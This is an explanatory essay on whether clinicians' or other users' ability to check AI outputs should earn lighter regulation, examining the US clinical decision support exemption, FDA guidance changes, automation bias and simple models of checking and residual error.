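# Should the User's Ability to Verify an Output Set an AI System's Risk Tier?

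## What does it mean for a user to verify an AI system's output?

Verifying an AI system's output means checking it, ideally before anyone relies on it. The output may be a warning, a diagnosis, a summary or a block of code, and the person who receives it usually has to decide whether to act on it. Lawmakers and regulators in several fields count on users to check outputs, and some of their rules apply lighter scrutiny to a system when its user is able to do so. The clearest example is an exemption in US law for clinical software when a health professional can review the basis for its output. Whether such a rule is a good idea depends partly on what "able to check" means, which is not obvious.

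Two hypothetical medical outputs show the difficulty. In the first, a pharmacist enters a new prescription, and the software shows an alert that the drug interacts with one the patient already takes, with a link to the drug's official label. In the second, an oncologist asks an AI system how to treat a patient and receives a 20-page review that draws on 60 papers and recommends one treatment over the others. The review is a synthesised output, meaning one that combines many sources or steps into conclusions that no single source contains.

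### Where verifiability enters a rule

A risk tier is a regulatory class that determines how much scrutiny a system gets. The EU's AI Act has four. According to *Risk levels*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, the Act bans some systems, such as social scoring, requires a conformity assessment for high-risk ones, such as credit scoring, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and leaves spam filters largely unregulated. US medical devices fall into Class I, II or III, from low risk to high. Software that US law does not count as a device falls outside these classes. It makes sense to treat that software as a tier too, the one with no scrutiny, because much of the dispute over checking is about which products belong in it.

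Verifiability is how well a given user, with given time, knowledge and tools, could find out whether an output is correct. A rule can use verifiability at three points, the first being to decide whether the rule applies at all. For example, under the US exemption, software is not a medical device if it meets every one of a set of conditions, including that its maker intends it to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations.

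Verifiability can also help determine a system's risk tier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised this possibility in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither guidance nor policy. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, since patients may be less able to judge an output's reliability.

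Finally, the user's ability to check an output could affect how much evidence the maker must supply. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's alert, describes the FDA's idea that it could expect more testing and monitoring for devices with higher risk profiles. If the user's ability to check counted towards that profile, two products in the same class could need quite different evidence. A mistake about that ability would probably do less harm here than at the threshold for device regulation, where it would take the product out of regulation as a device entirely.

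In all three places, the reasoning depends on how risk is defined. Under the AI Act, as the Bundesnetzagentur explains, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Checking might make a wrong dose less likely to reach the patient, but it doesn't make the dose less toxic. Whether it lowers the probability of harm depends on what exactly the user checks.

### Correct, well founded, or successful

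*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines verification strictly, as the process of determining whether an answer is correct. The pharmacist can come close to that by finding the passage on interactions in the label and comparing it with the alert. This confirms only that the alert matches the label, which she takes on trust, but that is good enough for most purposes.

Basis review means examining the sources, data or method behind an output, which may or may not show whether the output is correct. The US exemption concerns this kind of review. In its guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, what data they relied on, how the algorithm performed in clinical studies, and which of the patient's data were missing. A clinician who read all of this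 would know a good deal about how a recommendation was produced, but might still not know whether it was right for her patient.

Fok and Weld identify two ways in which an answer's correctness can differ from the soundness of its basis. An answer can be plausible but wrong. The oncologist's review might cite sound trials and report them accurately, yet recommend a poor treatment because it gave too much weight to trials in younger patients. An answer can also be right for the wrong reason. The review might misread a trial and still recommend the best treatment, and an oncologist who spots the misreading may then reject good advice. To avoid that mistake, she has to work out the answer from scratch, so the review saves her no time.

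Checking the basis for an output settles more for some questions than for others, even when the explanations take the same form. Fok and Weld compare two AI answers that each come with highlighted text. One names Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that states it, so the reader can verify the answer at a glance. The other calls a film review positive and highlights its warm phrases, though the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted phrases all appear in the review, but the answer is wrong. The drug alert resembles the birthplace question, while the 60-paper review looks more like the film example, since its citations can all be accurate even if its conclusion is not.

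Some evidence suggests that the difference matters in practice. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 comparisons from earlier experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice and explanations. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in only five. Those five were also the only clear cases in which person and AI together did better than either alone. Three more looked like successes, but people in those experiments did just as well without the explanations. The pattern is suggestive but doesn't test Fok and Weld's theory, because they classified the explanations themselves after the results had been published.

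Users may also judge an output by its result, such as whether the patient got better, but the result is a poor guide to whether the output was correct. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications, identical in every recorded detail, for which an AI system gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. It would be odd to call the advice right in one case and wrong in the other when nobody could have told the cases apart. Likewise, if the best available treatment helps six patients in ten, recommending it is correct even for the four it doesn't help. Results also arrive after the decision, too late to prevent an error. A hospital or manufacturer with records of many patients can use results to detect a system that errs too often, but a clinician with one case cannot.

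### Being able to check, checking, and catching the error

Suppose the drug alert is wrong because the label describes an interaction only with the injected form of the drug, and this patient takes tablets. The pharmacist has the link and the training to discover this, so the alert is verifiable for her. But she may never click the link, or she may click it, skim the passage and miss the word "intravenous". Being able to check the alert, checking it and finding the error are separate things, and a rule that establishes one does not establish the others.

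*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three preconditions for monitoring a system well: the relevant information must be available, the person must notice the telling cue in it, and she must interpret that cue correctly. She also needs the authority and the practical means to intervene. Giving the oncologist all 60 papers meets only the first precondition. She must still notice that the review misreports a trial from one of them, understand that the misreported figure undermines the review's conclusion, and be free to change the treatment plan.

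Motivation matters as well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) stresses that overseers need more than understanding and control: they must also be willing to do the job attentively. Willingness depends on what checking costs, and *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) contains a small model of that choice. A worker hands a task to an AI system that is right with probability $p_a$. She chooses a level of checking effort $s$, pays a cost $C_v(s)$ for it, and catches an error, if there is one, with probability $\phi(s)$. The chance that the task contains an error and she catches it is therefore

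$$(1-p_a)\,\phi(s),$$

and the chance that an error slips past her is $(1-p_a)(1-\phi(s))$. Effort and detection are different quantities in this model, as they should be. It also has an awkward property for anyone who wants to regulate on the strength of ability. A small change in the worker's skill, or in the AI's, can tip her abruptly from checking the system's work to accepting it unchecked. If the change is in the AI's skill, she could have caught errors just as well as before. It has simply stopped being worth her while to look.

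The three things call for different measurements. *Alignment Debt* (2025) reports a survey of the act: whether people say they verify AI outputs at all, and how many sources they consult when they do. Neither figure shows whether they caught anything. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, offer a formula for verifiability in programming that is really a measure of success:

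$$V(H,C)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{A}(s_H,\,y^*)\big].$$

Here $H$ is the human user, $C$ is the coding system, $s_H$ is the user's judgement of an output, $y^*$ is the true verdict, and $\mathcal{A}$ scores how well $s_H$ agrees with $y^*$. $V$ is the average score over many outputs. The formula usefully makes the definition depend on the particular user. But if $\mathcal{A}$ is plain accuracy, someone who glances at each output and approves everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will score 95%. The detection rate is more informative for a regulator. It is the share of wrong outputs that users who check them recognise as wrong, and it is zero for a user who approves everything.

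### An output, a user and a setting

Rules that base an AI system's risk tier on the user's ability to verify its output are about the user's position, but people often speak of verifiability as a fixed property of a system or a kind of task. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), for example, defines it as a number between 0 and 1 for how far a machine can check correctness automatically. The number is high for an algorithm that comes with a suite of tests and low for product strategy. This definition is useful when a machine does the checking, but it leaves out the user.

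Outputs of the same task can differ in how hard they are to verify. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) treats this difficulty as a property of the individual claim. In a logic puzzle about who owns which pet, a single clue may be enough to refute "the Dane owns the dog", while refuting a different answer may require combining several clues. A user can expose a wrong common fact by looking it up, and may expose a wrong solution to a set of equations by putting the numbers back into one of them. Some open questions have no answer to check against. One chatbot can answer all of these kinds of question, so asking whether the chatbot as a whole is verifiable is not very informative.

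Fok and Weld observe that if an AI system claims a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. But a bad path does not prove that no good one exists. If the system instead claims that one of three exits is the nearest, a path to that exit hardly helps, and they conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to every exit. "This treatment is the best option" is a claim of that kind. To check it, the oncologist needs to know about the alternatives, including any studies that the review left out, and a list of 60 citations cannot show her those. She can check a drug alert by clicking its link, but she gets no link when the software wrongly fails to show an alert.

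Users need some understanding of what a right answer looks like to check an AI system's output. In work on group problem-solving that Fok and Weld draw on, the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos set the condition that people who cannot solve a problem themselves must know enough to recognise the solution when someone shows it to them. An oncologist may meet this condition for the treatment review. Her patient probably does not, and a general practitioner may fall somewhere between. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA's discussion paper also raises the difference between generalists and specialists. Less expert users may also check different things. Wang and colleagues report that experienced programmers prefer to inspect the details of the code, while novices may rely on plain-language explanations and on what they can see the program do. Both can seem right to a novice even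 when the code contains a bug.

Verification also depends on the setting, above all the time available. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the review condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the output. Urgency also worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. An emergency physician whose patient is deteriorating could in principle follow the label link, but she may be unable to check an output that a specialist could check in an hour.

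Even the specialist could not check the whole treatment review in an hour. At fifteen minutes a paper, reading the sources would take her 15 hours, and anyone else who wanted to verify the review would have to repeat that work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) draws attention to this asymmetry in scientific writing, where an author builds an argument once but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Good design can reduce the work. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and points out those that best match the patient. But the example also assumes that the professional has "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies, which no feature of the software can guarantee.

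### The same problem in AI safety research

Researchers who work on the safety of advanced AI call a version of this difficulty scalable oversight. They also use the term for methods that let people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a British government institute's research agenda, describes the problem as arising in tasks where expertise, cost or time limits human evaluation.

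Some writers use "scalable oversight" more narrowly. For Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, it means weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. The broader sense matters for regulation because regulators are in much the same position as researchers. Both want human judgement as a safeguard, especially where AI is useful because human judgement is weak, scarce or slow. *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls this a potential "dependency trap", because people want AI to extend their abilities where expert judgement is unreliable or hard to get, but need that same judgement to be confident that the AI is reliable there. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses a similar point by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who see something circular in relying on humans to monitor systems designed to improve on human performance.

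Users may be unable to verify output they could understand if there is too much of it to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They are writing about AI laboratories, where models now write most of the code, but the oncologist faces the same problem. She could follow any one of the 60 papers, but she does not have 15 hours to go through them all before the patient's appointment.

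## Why might checkable outputs deserve lighter regulation?

The US exemption for clinical software comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. While the bill was headed to the Senate, Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises medical device companies, made the basic case for the exemption in Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software*. He said that if a physician can see all the information behind a recommendation and double-check it, the software is only supporting the physician's work, and the FDA should not regulate it. The industry clearly stood to gain from that conclusion, but the argument has considerable merit and applies well beyond medicine.

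### The case for lighter scrutiny

A wrong output does little harm if someone catches it in time. If a pharmacist checks a drug alert and finds that it applies only to injections, she loses a few minutes and her patient still gets the right tablets. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, read the Cures Act exemption as a decision by Congress that a physician's power to override software adds "a significant layer of patient safety". A regulator that ignored this protection would overstate the software's risk.

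Checking an output is also often faster than doing the work. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, includes a workflow in which an expert reviews every output. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates that review time alone limits the speed-up from GPT-5, a 2025 model, to 3.6 times, which implies a review took a little over a quarter as long as doing the task by hand. Once experts also redo the outputs that fail, the speed-up falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. So a user can check every output and still save time, though not much.

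The saving depends on having a short check to run. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that judging whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible takes essentially the same competence as doing the work. And when a machine produces the output, checking it can cost far more than producing it. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), AI agents fact-checked AI-written misinformation. The cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 US cents, and checking it cost over 20 cents. This doesn't refute the argument, because a clinician compares the effort of checking with the effort of working out the answer herself, not with the software's running costs. But it does mean that outputs can outgrow anyone's capacity to check them.

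Regulators' time is also limited, and the more of it they spend on software whose users reliably catch its mistakes, the less time they have for software that nobody can check. Grieman and Early (2023), in *A Risk-based Approach to AI Regulation*, consider it unreasonable to examine every use of AI equally closely, given how fast developers produce new ones. They point out that a program that composes music doesn't need the oversight of a self-driving car. Too much scrutiny can also hurt patients. Thorogood, Touré and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic database software as medical devices*, warn that onerous rules, or even uncertainty about which rules apply, can discourage people from developing and sharing useful tools. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary similarly presented the January revision of the agency's guidance on clinical decision support software as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation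 and promote innovation", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

Finally, the exemption gives makers a reason to show their sources. Software that bases its advice on secret data does not qualify, which Evans and Ossorio call "a strong nudge" towards transparency, at least with physicians. The benefit can be large because, as *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* notes, making work slightly easier to verify helps everyone who checks it later. If a maker spends 100 hours linking each claim to the passage that supports it, and the links save five minutes on each of 10,000 outputs, users save more than 800 hours in total.

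Makers may not design software with checkable outputs unless they are encouraged to. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes that early AI products caught on in areas such as chatbots and image generation, where people can judge the results with almost no effort. But it predicts that the cost of automating work will fall faster than the cost of verifying it, which would tempt firms to deploy systems whose work nobody has checked. Lighter regulation for checkable software would give firms a reason to make that work easier to check.

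### Checking the output instead of explaining the model

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that AI can be deployed in sensitive fields before researchers can explain its inner workings, provided people can check its outputs independently. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how a surgeon's brain reaches decisions, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, malpractice liability and the power to withdraw permission. Understanding a model's inner workings also doesn't guarantee control over it. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect information about hazards inside a model and how well the model's outputs reflected that information.

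Grieman and Early still give a reason to want insight into how a system works. They describe an image classifier that tells tigers from polar bears by the background, grass or snow. It could score 95% or more on a test and still call a tiger in the snow a polar bear. This is a good argument against approving a system on its test scores, but a weaker one against relying on checks of each output, since anyone who looks at the photograph will see the tiger. Such checks don't help when the user can't recognise an error, as with a patient reading a treatment plan.

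*The Open-Box Fallacy* gives less support to exemptions than its slogan might suggest. Many of the checks it describes, such as clinical trials, crash statistics and computer-checkable proofs in mathematics, are not made by the user. Independent checkability is also only one of six conditions that Konrad and colleagues set for deployment. The others are a defined domain of use, monitoring after release, a named party who is accountable, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Strength on one condition cannot make up for the absence of another. They rate US medicine highly on checking and poorly on monitoring. A 2024 review found plans for a prospective study after release in the documents of only 62 of 692 AI devices that the FDA had approved. Software that falls outside device regulation owes the FDA no such study. Users' ability to check outputs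 gives a regulator a reason to stop demanding explanations of the model, but it does not by itself justify ending monitoring.

### Putting numbers on the argument

How much lighter should regulation be? *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that regulation by risk is incomplete until someone defines risk in a way that others can measure. For a single output, a simple definition is

$$\text{expected harm}=p\,(1-c\,d\,a)\,s.$$

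Here $p$ is the chance that the output is wrong, $c$ is the chance that the user checks it, $d$ is the chance that a user who checks detects the error, $a$ is the chance that the correction then comes in time, and $s$ is the severity of the harm if it doesn't. The user stops an error with probability $c\,d\,a$, so the residual error, meaning the share of outputs that are wrong and that people still act on, is $p\,(1-c\,d\,a)$.

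Take two tools whose errors are equally severe, and suppose that every correction comes in time.

| Tool | Wrong outputs ($p$) | Outputs checked ($c$) | Errors caught when checked ($d$) | Residual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4% | 60% | 50% | 2.8% |
| B, which users cannot check | 1% | 0% | n/a | 1% |
| A, with better checking | 4% | 90% | 90% | 0.76% |

A rule based only on verifiability would put tool A in the lighter tier, though nearly three times as many errors get through as with tool B. Tool A does better than tool B only if its users stop more than three-quarters of its errors. They can't do that by checking 60% of outputs, because even if they caught every error in those, 1.6% of all outputs would still be wrong and in use. If they checked 90% of outputs and caught 90% of the errors in them, fewer errors would get through than with tool B. Which tool does better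 therefore depends on how often users check and how many errors they catch, and someone has to measure both.

Late corrections can undo the benefit of good checking. If half the corrections to tool A come too late, the 0.76% in the last row becomes 2.4%. Volume also matters, because the formula covers one output and a regulator cares about the total. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a hypothetical review agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications it receives. Harmful approvals rise by half, even though each decision is safer.

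The formula also makes simplifications that mostly make checking look more effective than it is. It treats all errors as equally severe and equally easy to find, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people reading a long log of an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The formula also omits the harm users do when they reject a correct output. Evans and Ossorio note that a physician's override can backfire, for example when she ignores well-established knowledge presented by the software.

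### Verifiability depends on the user

A risk tier usually applies to a product, but verifiability varies with the user. Suppose that 4% of tool A's outputs contain errors, and that specialists and patients each check 60% of the outputs. If specialists catch 90% of the errors in the outputs they check and patients catch 10%, the residual error rate is 1.8% for specialists and 3.8% for patients. The software is the same in both cases, so its own error rate seems a sounder basis for classification than a rate that roughly doubles when the user changes.

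But a system's error rate also depends on the task. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to be right on one beyond its abilities. They conclude that regulators should authorise particular uses rather than a model in general. Device law already works roughly this way. Thorogood and colleagues explain that the maker's intended use is the main test of whether software counts as a medical device. The US exemption likewise covers software for health professionals, while the FDA still applies its device policies to software for patients or caregivers that meets the definition of a device.

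AI developers also have some control over how hard their systems' outputs are to check. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the display of an AI agent's work, people took less time to find errors. A regulator might want to reward that kind of improvement.

The objection therefore defeats a rule that labels a product "verifiable" once and for all, but not necessarily one that specifies the user and the setting. Such a rule still works poorly for general-purpose chatbots, which have no single intended user, and for outputs that only an expert could check, since experts need the tool least.

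### Users check less as tools improve

The error rate and the checking rate move together, although the formula gives them separate symbols. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by the business scholars Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. People may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. Over a longer period, a reliable tool gives an organisation less incentive to maintain the expertise needed to detect errors, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026).

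Making a tool more accurate can therefore leave people worse off. If tool A's error rate falls from 4% to 3% and its users stop checking, residual error rises from 2.8% to 3%. Users who check more effectively lose more protection when they stop. If they had been checking 90% of outputs and catching 90% of the errors in them, residual error would rise from 0.76% to 1% even if the tool's error rate fell from 4% to 1%.

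Lijo's model of checking offers a partial reply. Suppose that an error, if there is one, takes $\kappa$ minutes to find on average. Repairing it costs $R$ minutes, and missing it costs $K$ minutes later on. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding an error in that minute, multiplied by the $K-R$ minutes saved, comes to more than one minute. That chance shrinks as the search goes on. A worker who knows the tool's error rate stops when the chance that an error has escaped her falls to

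$$p^{*}=\frac{\kappa}{K-R}.$$

With Lijo's example values of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with one that escapes, $p^{*}$ is about 0.85%. The user spends about 12 minutes checking each output if the tool is wrong 10% of the time, and about 4 minutes if it is wrong 2% of the time, but the residual error is the same. Lijo writes that "A better model makes the work faster, not cleaner". This holds until the tool's error rate drops below 0.85%, when it makes sense for the user to stop checking.

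In Lijo's model, checking less is not a sign of carelessness. Regulators still have a strong reason to care about verifiability, because the residual error of a tool worth checking depends on how long errors take to find. If better links to sources halve that time, residual error also halves. The exact results depend on Lijo's assumption about how searching works. The model also assumes that the worker treats the harm from a missed error as her own, even when it falls on someone else.

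She also has to know how reliable the tool is. If she believes that a tool with a 10% error rate is wrong only 1% of the time, she checks for less than a minute, and about 8.5% of all outputs get past her with errors. Lijo tested this part of the model on AI reviewers, not people. When he told a reviewer that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Whether people would react as strongly is unclear, but the result suggests that a user's ability to check helps little unless the maker gives an honest error rate. Establishing that rate takes work. To show with 95% confidence that a tool's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold, someone would have to audit 352 of its outputs for that kind of task and find no errors.

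The checking rate can also be changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book on AI programming systems, describes research in which people engaged more with verification when it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more salient. Wharton adds that oversight takes less effort when people can tell where a tool is likely to fail. So a regulator could reasonably give credit for checking, but it would need to measure the checking again after each substantial update, including updates that make the tool more accurate.

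### The burden and the blame

Lighter scrutiny of the maker can mean more work for the user. If each check takes five minutes, checking 10,000 outputs would take clinicians, who are also scarce, more than 800 hours. Fluent outputs make this problem worse. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI outputs can signal competence without being accurate, which leaves the user to check their accuracy.

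Whoever is expected to check an output may also be blamed when it is wrong. Evans and Ossorio point out that the US exemption depends on what the maker intends, so software can qualify even if it fails to explain itself. A maker can tell physicians to verify every recommendation independently, even if the explanation is too opaque for a reasonable physician to criticise. A physician who relies mainly on the software is then going against its label and is generally liable for injuries. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of flawed clinical software, finds something similar in Australia, where the clinician's role as an independent decision-maker helps to shield developers from regulators' attention.

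A clinician is responsible for her patient's care whether or not the software she uses is exempt from review before release, and she may know facts that the software was never designed to consider. If the maker hid the software's sources, she would have the same duty but fewer means of carrying it out. Lawmakers could also exempt a maker from that review and still hold it liable for the harm its errors cause.

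That defence works if makers must show that users can and do catch errors. It works less well for the exemption as Evans and Ossorio describe it, because evidence that physicians don't understand the software's reasoning would not normally disqualify the product. The maker has more control than anyone else over the error rate, and a good deal of control over how hard the errors are to find. But it gets the same exemption whether users catch 90% of errors or 10%, so it has little reason to find out how many they catch.

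## When does US law exempt clinical software that a clinician can review?

Congress created the US exemption in December 2016, when the Cures Act added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section excludes certain software functions from the legal definition of a medical device, so their makers don't need FDA clearance or approval to sell them. Its wording contains nothing about how many errors clinicians catch. The FDA calls the exempt functions non-device clinical decision support (CDS). CDS is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about patient care. The exemption applies to individual functions, not whole products. If a hospital program contains both an exempt function and a device function, the FDA may regulate only the device function, though it may consider how the exempt one affects it.

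### The four criteria

The statute is available on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site. The FDA divides the exemption into four criteria, and a function must meet all of them:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records, clinical studies or practice guidelines.
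3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats an individual patient.

The last criterion on the list, the review criterion, has two parts. The software must let the professional examine the basis for its advice, and the maker must not intend her to rely primarily on that advice when deciding. Neither part concerns how often the advice is wrong. The word "primarily" also allows considerable reliance. A clinician who gives the software's advice the same weight as her own view is not relying primarily on it, yet the advice could still determine her choice in a close case.

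Congress did not exempt software just because a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that ranks possible diagnoses from the size, shape and appearance of an abnormality in an image. The agency tells readers to assume that an example meets any criterion it is not described as failing, and this one fails only the two criteria about data. The FDA therefore treats the software as a device even while assuming that a professional can review the basis for the ranking. A radiologist can often recheck a suspicious spot on a scan in less time than an oncologist needs to read one trial report, yet software that analyses scans is still regulated as a device, while software that analyses published trials may be exempt. Ease of checking doesn't explain this difference, though there may be good reasons for it, including the FDA's long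 history of regulating imaging software.

### What the maker discloses

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include several kinds of information to meet the review criterion, but a maker may use another approach that achieves the same end. Most of the recommended kinds of information are the same for every patient.

| Recommended disclosure | Same for every patient? | Problem it could reveal |
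| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use, users and patient population | Yes | The maker did not design the software for patients like this one |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | Yes | Someone took a measurement the wrong way |
| General method, such as a meta-analysis, an expert panel or machine learning | Yes | The method suits the question badly |
| Data behind the algorithm | Yes | The data left out people like this patient |
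| Results of clinical validation studies | Yes | The software performs poorly in this patient's group |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or corrupted values | No | The recommendation depends on an incomplete record |

The first five items help a clinician judge how far to trust the software in general, and they can give her reason not to use it for an unusual patient. Only the last item is about her own patient. She can use it to notice missing information, such as a kidney test, but not to detect a wrong conclusion that the software draws from a complete record.

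Some of the FDA's worked examples go further than this list. In one, software suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease by applying practice guidelines. It identifies the guidelines and describes how the patient's details match their criteria for each treatment. A clinician can check whether the software applied the guidelines correctly, much as the pharmacist can compare a drug alert with a label, because the guidelines already contain the answer. When software ranks cancer drugs by weighing many studies, the clinician can see which studies it used, but there is no single document to check the ranking against.

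The FDA asks for less detail in its 2026 guidance than it did in the 2022 version. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a commentary by two medical device lawyers, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write that the 2022 guidance seemed to impose requirements that were "virtually impossible to meet". The FDA now asks for a summary of the general approach that suits the user's needs for detail, puts the most important information first, and avoids overload. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this change for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. Clinicians may also benefit, since they are more likely to read a short summary than a long one, but the maker chooses what the summary includes.

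Disclosure still affects a product's legal status. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the more of a "black box" the software is to professionals, the greater the risk that the FDA will call it a device.

### How the FDA's reading changed

In its 2019 draft guidance, the FDA sorted software partly by whether it "drives" or "informs" a clinician's decisions. The September 2022 final guidance replaced this distinction with a stricter test, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022). Software no longer counted as supporting a professional if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment, if its maker intended it for time-critical decisions, or if it replaced the professional's judgement. As a result, various functions that would have been exempt under the draft no longer were, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final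 CDS Guidance*.

The FDA's 2022 test excluded software from the exemption if it gave one answer instead of a list of options, and it treated a risk score for a particular disease as one such answer. The FDA was concerned about automation bias, because a professional who sees a single answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information. Ropes & Gray objected that part of the agency's reading was narrower than Congress had intended. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, an insurer's commentary, recounts that Senator Bill Cassidy also complained in April 2024 that the guidance departed from the Cures Act.

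On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced the 2022 guidance without asking for public comment. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the recommendation criterion. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets every other criterion, the agency now intends not to enforce the device requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's alert, says this allows such software to count as non-device CDS. Gonzalez and Newberger read the policy more narrowly, as leaving the software a device in law, and the FDA's wording supports them. The agency treats some risk scores the same way.

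KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), a commentary for clinicians, notes that the FDA declined to define "clinically appropriate" in the new policy, so developers decide when a single recommendation is justified. But a clinician would want to check few things more than whether there really is only one good option. If the software wrongly rules out a second treatment, she sees one recommendation with sound evidence behind it and no sign of an alternative, whereas a list of options would at least have given her something to compare.

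The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias, and most of its discussion of time pressure, from the recommendation criterion to the review criterion. It now considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when judging whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that this changes little in practice, because urgent software already counted as a device. But in 2022 urgent software did not qualify for the exemption partly because the FDA did not regard it as supporting a decision at all, whereas the main objection now is that the user won't have time to check it.

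That is a claim about how people behave, and the FDA offers little evidence for it. Cooley notes that the agency still cites a single 2004 paper on automation bias, from an aerospace institute, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. In Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, Gary Weissman, a medical researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, objects that the guidance assumes clinicians cannot adequately review advice in a time-critical emergency, although nobody has clearly defined such an emergency or what it means to understand the basis for a recommendation. The FDA may well be right about urgency, but it should draw on the many automation bias experiments run since 2004, because it makes a product's legal status depend on whether people can check it.

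The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29 to delete a reference to time-critical decision-making on pages 13 and 14, which the revision history describes as a minor correction to match the January 6 update. In the 2022 version, a note in the section on review stated that time-critical software would also fail the recommendation criterion. The note now mentions only software that replaces or directs a professional's judgement. Time-critical software is still a device. For example, the FDA still lists alarms that warn of stroke or sepsis as devices.

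Medmarc describes the January revision as a significant relaxation, while Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift because so many existing policies remain. Both descriptions are fair, because the FDA moved the legal boundary of the exemption only a little but widened the range of products it leaves alone. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the agency has sometimes been too conservative about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, since an improperly validated risk score can endanger patients.

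### What separates exempt software from a device

One of the FDA's examples is a software function that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone linked to heart failure. Gonzalez and Newberger report that the FDA would exercise enforcement discretion over this function, but would require review before sale if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA would also regulate the function if it used genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation.

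The objection to the genetic data is easy to understand. If medicine has not established what a gene variant means, a clinician has no accepted knowledge to check its effect on the score. The objection to the 24-hour version is harder to understand, because its inputs and explanation could be identical to those of the permitted version, with the clinician just having less time. Gonzalez and Newberger say it is unclear where the line falls between these two cases.

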